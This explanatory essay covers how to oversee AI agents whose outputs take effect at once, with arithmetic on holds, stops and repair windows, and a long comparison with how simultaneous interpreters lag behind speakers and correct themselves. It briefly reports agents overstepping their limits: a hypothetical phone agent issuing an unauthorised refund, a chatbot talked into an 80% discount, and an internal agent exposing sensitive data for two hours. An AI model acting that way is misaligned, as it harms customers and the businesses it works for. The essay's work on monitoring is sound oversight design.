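# Overseeing AI agents whose outputs take effect before anyone can review them

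## What it means for an output to take effect before review

A real-time agent is an AI system whose words or actions take effect as it produces them, or within seconds. Examples include voice agents that answer a company's phone and programs that trade shares, publish text as they write it or change records in a database. Most oversight of AI assumes that somebody can review an output before it takes effect, but a real-time agent leaves too little time for that. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that tools for acting directly, such as by editing files, running code or executing financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use between November 2024 and February 2026.

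For example, a phone agent might handle returns for a shoe retailer with a 30-day limit. A caller who bought boots 45 days ago asks whether it is too late to return them. The agent says that the limit is 60 days and that it is refunding 180 dollars to the caller's card, and in the same turn it sends the refund instruction to the payment system. The turn lasts perhaps six seconds. By the time a supervisor could open the transcript, the caller has heard the wrong limit and the refund is being processed.

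The retailer is invented, but companies already sell agents for this job. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division added functions, including refunds, to its customer-service agents in November 2026. The speed is also realistic. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* describes a voice model that decides many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool.

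### Hold, stop and repair

The retailer could have intervened at three points. It could have held the output, which means keeping it back until it passes a check. The refund instruction would have waited in a queue while a separate program compared the purchase date with the returns policy. That program is a monitor, which is a person or program, separate from the agent, that checks outputs as the agent produces them. A guardrail is an automatic check that can block or cut off an AI system's output.

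Stopping an output means interrupting it while it is still running. This is mainly useful with streaming, where the system delivers an output piece by piece while still generating the rest. A guardrail monitoring the agent's speech could cut it off just after "sixty days". The caller would have heard the wrong number of days but no promise of money.

Any repair comes after the output has taken effect. The agent might correct itself in its next sentence, or an employee might call back and charge the card again. The new charge would be a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action without erasing it, so both entries would stay on the caller's statement.

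The repair window is the time after an output takes effect during which someone can still fully correct its harm. For the false rule, the window may be no longer than the call. A caller who hears the right number ten seconds later has lost nothing, but one who hangs up and spends the 180 dollars on another pair has acted on the false rule, and an apology won't undo that. The residual loss is the harm that remains after the best available repair. An action is irreversible if no later action can restore the earlier state with acceptable effort or expense. Irreversibility is a matter of degree and depends heavily on the software involved.

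Two cases in Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* show how much residual losses can differ. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after his flight. He claimed in time, the airline refused, and a Canadian tribunal awarded him damages. The flight was already over, so money was the only remedy. In February 2026, a small British business described a customer who had spent an hour talking its chatbot into an 80% discount on an order worth thousands of pounds. The ordering system rejected the chatbot's coupon code, and the owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. Although the chatbot's words had taken effect, the discount never did, because the ordering system in practice worked as a hold.

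Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, divide oversight in a similar way, into steering before an agent runs, monitoring while it runs and auditing afterwards. Steering is broader than holding, since it covers the instructions and permissions that users set in advance, while a hold is for reviewing one particular output. They warn that detecting a failure only after the run reduces or eliminates the chance to intervene effectively. Yet the developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their software agents in real time and relied mostly on reviewing the final output. That is reasonable for small tasks whose output isn't used until the developer has reviewed it. On a phone line, what the agent says takes effect immediately, and Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, points out that a mistake may go unnoticed for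 hours or days.

The latency budget makes it hard to hold every output for review. This budget is the longest total delay a task tolerates, and it must cover producing an output, checking it and releasing it. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial voice systems and measured a delay of 0.90 seconds for the fastest. If callers tolerate 1.2 seconds of silence and transmission takes 0.1 seconds, 0.2 seconds remain for the check.

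But the six-second turn contained two outputs, a spoken answer and a refund, and the caller needed only the answer immediately. The retailer could have held the refund for a minute, or overnight, with little, if any, harm to anyone, but the agent needlessly issued it while speaking. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) offers a general version of this remedy, which is that control software should suspend only the steps that depend on a held action and let the others continue.

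### How much escapes before a stop

Where an agent produces a steady flow of outputs, a simple product gives the number that get out before anyone can halt it:

outputs that escape = output rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose the phone agent speaks 2.5 words per second, and a guardrail needs 0.8 seconds to detect a false statement, 0.2 seconds to decide to interrupt and 0.2 seconds to silence the line. The caller hears 2.5 × 1.2 = 3 more words, which is tolerable in most conversations.

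Now suppose the wrong rule is in the instructions of every agent the retailer runs, and together they issue 40 wrong refunds a minute. A supervisor notices after 30 minutes, takes 5 to decide and 1 to switch the agents off. By then the agents have issued 40 × 36 = 1,440 wrong refunds. An instant off-switch would have prevented 40 of them. Noticing after 3 minutes instead of 30 would have prevented 1,080.

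Slow detection is common in practice. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. An agent exposing one record per second would expose 7,200 in that time, and shutting it off a few seconds faster would hardly change the total.

Deciding can also be slow when a person has to do it. Passi and Singh describe a test in which a team of five AI agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Somebody reading at 240 words a minute would need half an hour to learn what the agents had done. This is why they say a pause button doesn't help users who cannot tell what the agent has done and when to press it.

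The formula counts outputs but doesn't account for their size, so it misleads when a single output does all the damage. If an agent issues one refund every ten minutes and a guardrail reacts in six seconds, an average of 0.01 further refunds go through before the agent stops, but the retailer has still lost the refund that triggered the guardrail. Stopping the agent after a single large action is too late, so the remaining options are to hold the action before it takes effect or repair the damage afterward. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly cautions that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work against agents that act faster than people can follow or whose actions nobody can reverse.

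### When holding is worth the delay

A hold costs something every time, including the many times when the output was fine. It pays when

p × d × R > cost of delay + cost of false alarms

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d the share of wrong actions that the check catches, and R the residual loss from a wrong action that goes through. The left side is the loss that the check prevents on an average action.

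Suppose the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong and a policy check catches 80% of those. Holding refunds for the check irritates some callers, which the retailer values at 10 cents per refund. The check also blocks 2% of correct refunds, and sorting out each of these takes 4 dollars of an employee's time, or about 8 cents spread over all refunds. Holding therefore costs about 18 cents per refund. If the retailer can usually recover wrong refunds and loses an average of only 2 dollars on each, the check prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × 2 dollars = 8 cents of loss per refund. Since that is less than the cost of holding, the retailer should let refunds through and repair the bad ones.

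Suppose the same agent can delete a business customer's account, including years of records that exist nowhere else. It wrongly deletes an account once in a thousand deletions, and the residual loss from each error is 10,000 dollars. With the same check and the same costs, the hold now prevents 0.001 × 0.8 × 10,000 dollars = 8 dollars of loss per deletion. This is a hundred times the benefit in the previous case, even though the error is fifty times rarer. At this error rate, any residual loss above 225 dollars justifies the hold.

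Realistic values of p are not always small. On *𝜏-voice*, Sierra's benchmark of simulated customer-service calls (Ray et al.), the best voice agent completed 67% of its tasks in April 2026, up from 30% in August 2025. The best text agents completed about 85%. Some failures may have been harmless because the agent did nothing, but if one in ten involved a wrong change to an account, the voice agent's p would have been about 3%.

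The value of d depends on the type of error. One popular kind of hold asks the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it. In its prompting guide for voice agents, OpenAI tells developers to have the agent confirm the amount, target and consequence with the user before any purchase, cancellation or payment. In the guide's example, the agent states the sum of $248.16 and asks whether to proceed. This catches a misheard amount or the wrong card, but it would not have caught the mistake with the boots. The caller did not know the returns policy and had every reason to say yes, so they would have approved the mistake. When the agent applies a wrong rule, only a check with access to the right rule has a d much above zero.

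Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers, which screen a model's outputs for policy violations, at first added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged. The cost of handling false alarms is harder to reduce, because a person often has to settle them. People in cybersecurity have worked on this problem for decades, yet analysts still face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of those in security operations centres experience burnout. Tired reviewers also miss real errors, so too many false alarms both raise the cost of the hold and lower d.

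The inequality treats each action separately, so it understates the value of a hold when errors repeat. A wrong rule in the agents' shared instructions produces the same wrong refund for every caller who asks. When a check catches one of these refunds, the retailer also learns that more will follow. This shortens the detection time, which accounted for most of the 1,440 refunds above.

### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

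Few organisations know p, d and R well enough to do this arithmetic. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, offers a coarser guide in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025). The paper defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the case to a person. How strong the detection should be depends on the stakes of the agent's actions, their reversibility, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do.

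| Factor | Calls for stronger detection | Calls for less | The refund call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to sensitive personal or financial data; statements that can create legal liability | Scheduling, summarising | High: the agent handles payments and speaks for the retailer |
| Reversibility | Starting payments, deleting data, sending communications | Working in a test environment; outside services that allow some actions to be undone | Low: a payment and a communication in one turn |
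| Affordances | Free choice and chaining of tools, memory across sessions, extended planning | Fixed tools and workflows, memory of one episode only | Modest, if the agent has a single refund tool |

Stakes and reversibility together give a rough estimate of R. Affordances affect p and d more than R, because the Partnership on AI expects agents with wide affordances to have subtler failures that cascade more. It recommends layering controls before actions, during execution and across steps, reasoning that no single control catches everything.

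The reversibility column classes every payment as irreversible, although a retailer's refund to a known customer is far easier to recover than a transfer to a stranger's account abroad. This cautious default suits an organisation until it has measured its residual losses, after which it can hold fewer actions for review.

### Why compare agents with simultaneous interpreters

Simultaneous interpreters have long worked under the same constraint. They translate a speech while the speaker is still talking, and may have to begin an English sentence before a German speaker has reached the verb. They cannot withdraw what they have said, because the audience has already heard it. The retailer's agent was in the same position if the caller was about to add that the boots were worn through.

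Interpreters also have to choose between waiting and speaking, and researchers can time how long they wait. The ear-voice span, the time between a speaker's word and the interpreter's rendering of it, shows how much delay interpreters accept to hear more before committing to a translation. Their self-repairs, the corrections they make to their own output while speaking, show which errors they caught and how soon. AI systems now interpret live speech too. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced a model that translates speech from more than 70 languages while keeping pace with the speaker.

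The errors interpreters miss are a poor guide to what a separate monitor would miss. Interpreters have to check their own output while listening, translating and speaking, so checking competes with the work for their attention. A company can run a monitor on separate hardware without taking resources from the agent. Interpreters do have the advantage of knowing what they meant to say, which an outside monitor has to infer from the output.

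Interpreters also work at human speed, one speaker at a time. If an interpreter misunderstands a term, the mistake affects only that interpreter's listeners, whereas a retailer's agents can make the same mistake on hundreds of calls at once.

Interpreters mostly produce words rather than actions. Listeners may act on a mistranslation, with grave results in a courtroom or a hospital, but the interpreter usually has a chance to correct it first, and a prompt correction leaves the listener in about the same position as an accurate translation would have. The false returns policy could be corrected in this way, but to correct the refund the retailer needs a second payment, which the caller may dispute or the card issuer may decline.

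## How far behind the speaker simultaneous interpreters work

Simultaneous interpreters usually speak about three seconds behind the speaker. In that time they have to hear enough of a sentence to understand it, work out how to translate it and start saying it, often while still finishing the previous sentence. Waiting longer lets them understand more but gives them more to remember.

### Measuring the span

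Researchers measure the ear-voice span by picking a word in a recorded speech, finding its equivalent in the interpretation and comparing the times. If a French speaker begins the word "budget" 12.4 seconds into a speech and the interpreter begins the English word at 15.1 seconds, the span at that point is 2.7 seconds. Some researchers measure from the end of the speaker's word instead, which gives a smaller figure. Some sample every fifth word, while others take one word every five seconds.

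Collard and Defrancq, in *Predictors of Ear-Voice Span, a corpus-based study with special reference to sex*, studied 180 interpretations of speeches in the European Parliament, most from 2008 and 2009. The recordings cover all six combinations of English, French and Dutch and last more than 14 hours in total. For about one in every ten words the interpreters said, Collard and Defrancq measured the delay between the start of the original word and the start of its rendering, making 10,864 measurements in all.

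The mean span was 3.03 seconds and the median 2.69. Half of the spans were between 2 and 4 seconds, 29% were shorter and 21% were longer. The speakers averaged 26 words every ten seconds, so the interpreters were on average about eight words behind. The longest span was almost 17 seconds. In eleven cases the span was negative, because the interpreter had guessed what was coming and said the word before the speaker did.

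The method makes interpreters look slightly quicker than they are. It can time only words that an interpreter rendered, so it leaves out passages that interpreters dropped after falling behind. Where the two languages order their words differently, Collard and Defrancq timed whichever word gave the shorter span. When "Union européenne" became "European Union", for example, they timed the adjective. They wanted to compare spans under different conditions, which requires consistency more than an exact average. Their average is still close to other results. Lee (2002), in *Ear Voice Span in English into Korean Simultaneous Interpretation*, also found a mean of 3 seconds, among eight professionals who were interpreting mostly for live television.

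### What lengthens or shortens the span

Collard and Defrancq tested sixteen possible influences and found a statistically significant effect for eight.

| Change | Estimated effect on the span |
|---|---|
| Speaker uses French instead of Dutch | 0.47 seconds shorter |
| Speaker uses English instead of Dutch | 0.28 seconds shorter |
| Interpreter works into French instead of Dutch | 0.35 seconds longer |
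| Interpreter works into English instead of Dutch | 0.32 seconds longer |
| Speaker says five more words in ten seconds | 0.15 seconds longer |
| Interpreter says five more words in ten seconds | 0.17 seconds shorter |
| Speaker talks for twice as long as the interpreter, instead of equally long | 0.13 seconds longer |
| Interpreter draws out one more word in ten seconds | 0.15 seconds longer |
| Interpreter says "um" once more in ten seconds | 0.12 seconds longer |
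| Interpreter makes one more false start in ten seconds | 0.09 seconds longer |

Goldman-Eisler reported in 1972 that interpreters usually wait for the predicate before they start interpreting a sentence. The result for Dutch speakers fits this, because the verb often comes last in Dutch, as it does in German. The interpreter's hesitations delay the output, but a difficult passage could also cause both the hesitation and the delay.

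All eight influences together account for only about 12% of the variation. The interpreter's sex and the length of the speaker's pauses made no difference. Much of the rest of the variation may come from factors Collard and Defrancq had no data on, such as the complexity of the sentences and the interpreters' preparation, experience and personal habits.

Janikowski and Chmiel (2025), in *Ear–voice span in simultaneous interpreting*, examined some of the factors that affect how far interpreters lag behind the speaker, using European Parliament speeches interpreted between Polish and English. The lag varied with the interpreter's experience, the direction of translation, the type of delivery and the speed of both speaker and interpreter. It also depended on where a sentence came in the speech and where a word came in the sentence, and it differed between individual interpreters.

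Contrary to researchers' expectations, working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds) had no effect on the span, and the interpreters did not shorten the span for numbers and proper names. Training handbooks advise them to shorten it because they cannot reconstruct a forgotten number from its context.

Researchers disagree about how the speaker's pace affects the span. In the European Parliament recordings, faster speech lengthened it a little. Lee found that faster speech shortened it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. His English speakers averaged more than 200 words a minute, compared with about 156 in the European Parliament. He suggests that at such speeds interpreters deliberately stay close to the speaker, because every second of lag means more words to remember.

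### Speaking too soon

A German speaker who says "Wir haben den Vorschlag gestern im Ausschuss" has mentioned a proposal, yesterday and a committee, but has not yet said whether "we" accepted or rejected the proposal. In English, that verb comes straight after "we". An interpreter who starts at once has to guess the verb or find a roundabout opening that fits either one.

*The Effects of Lag Time on Interpreter Errors* (Cokely, 1986) compared the number of errors in sign language interpreters' actual performances with how far the interpreters lagged behind the speaker. Interpreters with shorter lags made more errors. Cokely argues that the popular expectation that sign language interpreters keep in perfect time with the speaker makes their interpretations less accurate.

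The evidence from spoken languages is weaker. In Dutch interpretations of 32 French speeches at the European Parliament in late 2008, words that sounded like the French original were significantly more common when the interpreter was one or two seconds behind the speaker. This suggests that interpreters who follow closely sometimes echo the sound of a word instead of choosing the best equivalent. But when they followed closely, they were no more likely to copy French word order or to correct themselves in the ways that researchers had linked to speaking too early. Professionals may avoid most false commitments by following closely only when they can already tell where the sentence is going.

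Waiting also helps less when the interpreter has little to rearrange. Signing Exact English represents English word by word in signs. *Signing Exact English Transliteration* (2019) describes a test of 12 people who used it to relay speech at slow, normal and fast rates. Longer lags made them slightly less accurate, and fast speech reduced their accuracy much more. Because these signers keep the English word order, they can often sign a word correctly before they know how the sentence ends. The best delay therefore depends on how much the words still to come can change the right output.

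### Waiting too long

Lee compared sentences with spans under 2 seconds to those with spans over 4 seconds, judging accuracy by how well the Korean words corresponded to the English ones. Accuracy was 82.6% for the short spans and 66.8% for the long ones. Interpreters were also less accurate on the sentence after a long span (38.6%) than on the one after a short span (60.0%), and they began it later, 3.83 seconds behind the speaker instead of 2.85.

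He attributes this to sentences piling up. The average English sentence in his recordings lasted 4.5 seconds, so an interpreter who waits longer than 4 seconds is often still dealing with one sentence when the next begins. Korean adds to the load because its verb comes at the end, so the interpreter hears the English verb early and has to remember it until the Korean sentence is almost over. Interpreters who had fallen behind tried to catch up by talking faster. At long spans, interpreters produced 35% more syllables per minute than the speaker, compared with 18% more at short spans.

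Some of the loss of accuracy was probably due to sentence length. Sentences with long spans averaged 24.1 syllables, against 16.5 for those with short spans, and longer sentences are harder to interpret whatever the lag. But Lee also left out of the analysis the 148 of 555 English sentences that the interpreters skipped altogether. If they skipped some because they had fallen behind, lag harmed their performance more than his percentages show.

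Collard and Defrancq cite Lee's study, and one by Timarová and colleagues, to support the claim that accuracy falls once the lag exceeds 4 seconds. But Lee used 4 seconds only as a group boundary, and his comparison leaves out sentences with lags between 2 and 4 seconds, so accuracy could start to fall at 3 seconds or decline gradually as the lag grows.

It is also uncertain whether memory is what makes long spans harmful. If it were, interpreters with better working memory might keep longer spans, but Janikowski and Chmiel found no such effect. However, Collard and Defrancq mention research by Lamberger-Felber in which interpreters who had the text of the speech in front of them kept longer spans, presumably because they could look back at it. Both results make sense if memory only limits the longest lag an interpreter can sustain, and preference, language and the speech itself determine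 the usual lag below that limit.

Listeners also limit how far behind an interpreter can work. In a survey that Lee cites, nearly 90% of people who used conference interpreting were irritated by interpreters who paused for long or lagged far behind. Even with a perfect memory, an interpreter could not use a ten-second delay if the audience had stopped listening.

### How late a suggestion can arrive

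The interpreters in these studies were largely free to choose their own lag, but Fantinuoli and Montecchio (2022), in *Defining maximum acceptable latency of AI-enhanced CAI tools*, imposed one. They were interested in software that recognises what the speaker says and displays difficult items, such as numbers, on a screen for the interpreter. Recognition takes time, and some more advanced functions would take longer still, so the software's designers need to know how late a number can appear and still be useful.

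Eight students in the final year of a master's degree in conference interpreting interpreted a speech of 7 minutes and 15 seconds from English into their native Italian. The speech contained 25 numbers, ten of which had a referent (the thing the number counts or measures). The experimenters replaced each number in the audio with a beep and showed the number on a screen after a delay, so the students had to wait for it. The delay increased by 1 second with each section of the speech, from 1 second in the first to 5 seconds in the last.

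No student left out a number at any delay. They rendered 97.1% of the numbers correctly at both 1 and 2 seconds, 98.9% at 3 seconds, 93.1% at 4 and 94.9% at 5. Accuracy fell further for what the numbers referred to, from 100% at 3 seconds to 94.3% at 4 and 85.7% at 5. The students stumbled over 5.7% of the numbers at 3 seconds and 25.7% at 4.

Three evaluators also rated the whole passages around the numbers. They rated accuracy highest at a 2-second delay, marginally lower at 3 seconds and considerably lower at 5. Fluency was stable up to 3 seconds, deteriorated at 4 and was worst at 5. Fantinuoli and Montecchio conclude that interpreters can wait 2 seconds for a suggestion without losing quality and 3 seconds without major disruption. Scoring only the numbers would have missed most of the decline in quality at longer delays, because the students prioritized the numbers at the expense of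 everything else.

The experiment has serious weaknesses. The delays were always presented in increasing order, so their effect cannot be separated from the effects of practice, tiredness and the content of each section. Fantinuoli and Montecchio suggest that practice explains why the students rendered numbers better at 3 seconds than at 1. Tiredness could also explain part of the decline at 4 and 5 seconds.

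The sample is also tiny. Eight students and five numbers per delay would give 40 observations for each delay, but the percentages for stumbles and referents are consistent with only about 35. If there were 35, stumbles rose from two to nine between the 3-second and 4-second delays, and the count of correct numbers fell by about two.

Fantinuoli and Montecchio point out that professionals might cope with longer delays than students. Other languages might also give different results. The speed of the speech matters too. This speaker was slow, at 105.5 words a minute, so a 3-second delay amounted to about five words. At the pace of the European Parliament speeches, it would have been almost eight, and the students would have had more to remember while they waited.

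Still, the limit of about 3 seconds agrees with what the experimenters predicted from the average ear-voice span. An interpreter who would wait 3 seconds anyway loses little if a number appears during that time. Automatic checks should likewise add the least delay when they fit into a wait that the task already contains. A voice agent on the phone has less slack than an interpreter, because the caller is waiting for a reply and notices the silence.

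### Gile's Effort Model

Gile (1999), in *Testing the Effort Models’ tightrope hypothesis in simultaneous interpreting*, offers an explanation of why a little more delay, or a slightly harder sentence, can do so much damage. His Effort Model divides interpreting into listening and analysis (L), short-term memory (M) and speech production (P). All of these require attention, as does coordinating them, and an interpreter has only so much attention to give. Gile writes the total demand as

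TotC = C(L) + C(M) + C(P) + C(C)

where C(L) is the processing capacity that listening takes up, C(M) and C(P) are the same for memory and production, and C(C) is the capacity needed for coordination. He does not mean the plus signs as strict arithmetic, since the efforts may share some resources. He requires only that the total be at least as large as the demand of any one effort, or of any two together. Interpreters get into trouble when the total exceeds the capacity they have, or when they give too much attention to one effort and starve another.

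The resulting error may appear in a later sentence than the one that caused it. An interpreter may put so much attention into a long name that they get it right but lose the next sentence. Gile calls this a failure sequence. It would explain why, in Lee's 2002 study, accuracy was so low in the sentences that followed a long span.

Gile's tightrope hypothesis is that interpreters work close to full capacity most of the time. If so, even a small extra demand or a brief lapse in managing attention can cause an error, and errors should turn up in easy passages as well as hard ones. He had seen signs of competition for attention in consecutive interpreting, where the interpreter takes notes and waits for the speaker to stop before interpreting. Students who took notes more often failed to render proper names than students who only listened.

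To test the hypothesis, Gile recruited ten professional conference interpreters, nine of whom had worked regularly for 15 years or more. They interpreted a 100-second answer into French, and then immediately interpreted it again. George Fisher, the new head of Kodak, had given the answer at a press conference. It was fairly general, and Gile told the interpreters the French for its one technical term. He counted only flagrant errors and omissions, and asked at least two other interpreters to confirm them.

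In the first version, the ten interpreters made 62 errors and omissions at 17 points in the answer. None of these points caused problems for all ten, and eight caused problems for only one or two. If those eight passages had been difficult in themselves, more of these experienced interpreters should have had trouble with them.

The second version provides stronger evidence. Gile lost one interpreter's second recording and part of another's to technical problems, so he could compare nine people. They made fewer errors overall the second time, as one would expect after they had already heard the speech. But six of the nine made a total of 11 new errors at points they had interpreted correctly the first time. One first said "perhaps in a totally different way" and the second time said "certainly", reversing the speaker's caution. Another changed "scientists and engineers" to "scientists and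 technicians".

These interpreters had just shown that they could understand and translate the passages, so ignorance can't explain the new errors. Gile infers that they were short of capacity when they made them. He did not measure their capacity, however, and boredom at repeating a speech for an experiment might have caused similar errors. Gile acknowledges that tests of the model so far have used indirect and mostly rather crude methods, and that researchers need a way to measure attention during interpreting.

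### Capacity as well as delay

*Coping with speed* (Ruiz Rosendo and Galván, 2019) provides evidence that accuracy can fall even when the delay stays the same. Six expert and eleven novice interpreters translated a medical speech from English into Spanish. The speech was fast in the middle and moderate before and after. The interpreters' delay did not change significantly in the fast part, but both experts and novices were less accurate.

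Pauses also help, because they let an interpreter listen without speaking. In *Simultaneous Listening and Speaking in English into Korean Simultaneous Interpretation*, Lee (1999) analysed 30 recordings of eleven professional interpreters. The interpreters listened and spoke at the same time for 40% of the total speaking time, and were less accurate then than when they were only listening. They were also less accurate when interpreting speakers who paused less.

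Nine of the speeches in that study had two interpreters each, which allowed a fairer comparison. For the same speech, the interpreter who spent more time listening and speaking at once was more accurate. Listening while speaking is difficult, but an interpreter who can do more of it misses less of the speech.

A longer lag cannot make up for a lasting lack of capacity. If a speaker says 2.5 words a second and the interpreter can process only 2.25, the interpreter falls a quarter of a word further behind every second. After 20 seconds the backlog has grown by 5 words, and a lag of 3 seconds has become 5. Allowing one more second of lag makes room for only 2.5 more words, which takes ten seconds to fill. The lag shrinks again only if the speaker pauses or slows down, or if the interpreter speeds up or leaves something out.

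The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that checks an agent's words as the agent produces them, even if a buffer holds back a few words at a time. The buffer can absorb a brief slowdown in checking, but if checking remains slower than the agent's output, the buffer fills up and the monitor must skip words, let them through unchecked or make the agent wait.

Even a monitor on separate hardware will fall behind in the densest passages, where there is the most to check, if the company provides only enough capacity for the average load.

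## How interpreters notice and repair their own errors

Simultaneous interpreters correct themselves roughly once a minute. Each time, they have to notice the problem, stop, find better words and say them while the speaker keeps talking. Much of what researchers know about this process comes from studying ordinary speakers, who make many of the same slips without having to translate.

In *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, Levelt (1983) analysed 959 self-repairs by 53 Dutch-speaking adults. Each speaker had described 53 patterns of coloured dots connected by lines, so that a listener could draw the patterns from a recording. Because Levelt had the patterns, he could also find mistakes that the speakers never corrected, which is rarely possible with ordinary conversation.

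Levelt divides every self-repair into three phases. The speaker notices the trouble and interrupts the sentence, then pauses or says something like "uh", and finally makes the repair. For example, one speaker said, "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue." The speaker stopped three syllables after the wrong word, "left", said "uh", then went back to "from" and replaced "left" with "pink".

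### Inner and overt speech

On Levelt's account, speakers check their own speech by understanding it, much as they understand other people's. Before saying a phrase, they can check their inner speech, which is the plan for how the phrase will sound. They can also check their overt speech, which is what they say aloud. In both cases, they compare the speech with what they meant to say and with their standards for grammar, pronunciation and clarity. Levelt calls this a perceptual loop.

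Speakers might instead monitor production directly, for example by checking each word as they select it. Levelt thought this less likely because people already know how to understand speech, so they don't need a second ability just for checking their own. They also seem to be aware only of what they want to say and of the finished phrase, not of the steps in between. He acknowledged that the evidence was incomplete.

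Some speakers stopped so early that they must have noticed the error in inner speech. One said only the first consonant of "verticale" before switching to "horizontale". In 236 cases, a quarter of the total, the speaker hesitated or repeated a word but changed nothing. Levelt calls these covert repairs, because the speaker may have fixed something before saying it. Nobody can tell from the recording what the trouble was, or whether the speaker stopped over a false alarm.

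### How many errors ordinary speakers leave

Levelt checked every colour name in all 2,809 descriptions against the patterns. Speakers had corrected 218 wrong colours and left 254, or 54%, uncorrected. The share they corrected was highest, at 57%, when the colour was the last word of its phrase, and fell as low as about 15% when more of the phrase was still to come. Levelt's explanation is that speakers are busy planning at the start of a phrase and have more attention for checking towards the end. This fits Gile's view that the parts of an interpreter's task compete for limited attention.

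The speakers may have noticed some of the 254 errors and let them pass, so 54% is an upper estimate of the share they missed. Some speakers may also have misread a colour in the pattern and said exactly what they meant. Nothing depended on these descriptions, and people might be more careful when something does, such as when they give directions to an ambulance.

### Stopping and starting again

Levelt tested the rule that speakers stop as soon as they notice trouble, allowing for a reaction time of up to about 200 milliseconds. The rule fitted most of his data. Speakers stopped in the middle of phrases and words, sometimes leaving a fragment that could not have been a Dutch word.

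Speakers tended to finish words that were correct. They broke off inside the word 23% of the time when repairing an error, and only 7% of the time when the word was right but not precise enough. Levelt suggests that listeners take a broken-off word as a sign to disregard it, so speakers avoid breaking off words they want to keep.

The words speakers use between stopping and making a repair also help the listener. Speakers used an editing term, such as "uh", "no", "sorry" or "or", in 62% of error repairs but only 28% of repairs that made the wording more suitable. They often said "dus", the Dutch for "thus", which implies that the earlier words still hold, before repairs of the second kind but never before correcting an error. "Uh" was most common when the trouble was very recent. Speakers used it in 33% of the cases where they stopped inside a wrong word and 15% of those where they continued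 for at least another syllable.

The repair then has to fit grammatically with the phrase it interrupts. Levelt found that a repair sounds right if a listener could finish the interrupted phrase, add "and", continue with the repair and get a grammatical sentence. "To the right is a green, a blue node" passes, because "To the right is a green node and a blue node" is grammatical. "With his sister he talked frequently, uh, his mother he talked frequently" fails, because the speaker should have gone back to "with". In nearly all the recorded repairs, the editing term and the first word of the repair were enough to show which words the speaker was replacing.

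Like an interpreter, a voice agent that corrects itself has to make clear what it is correcting. If it says "sixty days" and, a sentence later, "thirty days", the caller may think that both apply. If it says "sixty days, sorry, thirty days", the caller knows that the second number replaces the first.

### Repairs that are ready before the speaker stops

Levelt assumed that speakers start planning a repair only after they stop talking. If so, the pause before the repair should last at least as long as it takes to plan a word. Blackmer and Mitton (1991), in *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech*, timed 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show. Many callers resumed faster than any existing model predicted. Blackmer and Mitton conclude that people can plan a correction while they are still talking. This also conflicts with the rule that speakers stop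 as soon as they notice an error, since anyone planning a correction has already noticed the error.

Laboratory experiments support this conclusion. *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors* (Nooteboom and Quené, 2019) reports an experiment in which 27 students repeated four-word Dutch tongue twisters as fast as they could, first from a screen and then from memory. When the students corrected a wrong consonant, they often did so with no measurable pause after stopping, so the right word must have been ready by then. The time between the error and the stop ranged from almost nothing to more than a second. Nooteboom and Quené suggest that speakers sometimes delay stopping until they have a repair ready.

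A second cause of the long delays is that speakers have two chances to notice an error. In *Testing a theory of repairing segmental speech errors*, Nooteboom and Quené reanalysed two experiments with 106 and 124 Dutch speakers. Participants read a series of word pairs silently and then, on a signal, said the last pair aloud. Several pairs in a row began with k and p, such as "kas piet", and the last pair reversed the order, as in "paf kiep". This led some people to say "kaf piep".

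The times from error to interruption fell into two overlapping clusters, with the boundary at 432 milliseconds. Nooteboom and Quené treat the 300 errors in the early cluster as caught in inner speech and the 152 in the late cluster as caught in overt speech. Because the clusters overlap, this misclassifies some errors. The two chances to catch an error come about half a second apart, or a little more than one word at 2.5 words per second.

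Even the errors that speakers caught early were audible. People take longer to stop speaking than to start, so someone who notices a slip in inner speech has usually begun to say it before they can stop. The listener hears something like "b- good beer". Nooteboom and Quené conclude that speakers very rarely fix such an error completely before it comes out. At least for slips of single consonants, then, inner monitoring seldom holds the error back and mostly cuts it off very early. Wrong words and wrong ideas may be different, because speakers settle on them earlier and have more time to notice them.

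Early detection also makes the repair faster. After catching an error in inner speech, speakers resumed without any pause in 38 of 288 cases (13%). After catching one in overt speech, they did so in 6 of 151 (4%). Nooteboom and Quené attribute this to competition between the right word and the wrong one, which are both active in memory while someone prepares to speak. If the speaker selects the wrong one, the right one remains available as a repair, but only briefly. A speaker who notices the error late has said more that needs correcting and has to search for the right word again.

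In Levelt's perceptual loop, speakers find their errors by listening to themselves, but competition between words can reveal an error without listening. Nooteboom and Quené cite research on people with aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke, in which success at self-monitoring correlated with the ability to produce speech, not the ability to understand it. In their own experiments, noise that drowned out the speakers' voices made almost no difference to how they detected errors. The speakers may have felt the wrong movement in their mouths. That would help interpreters, who have another person's voice in their headphones, catch slips of pronunciation but not fluent mistranslations, which feel no different from correct translations.

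### How often interpreters correct themselves

In *Self-Corrections in Simultaneous Interpretation*, Fellus (2005) counted 758 self-corrections, about one every 55 seconds, in 690 minutes of interpreting between Hebrew and English by nine professionals on 16 occasions.

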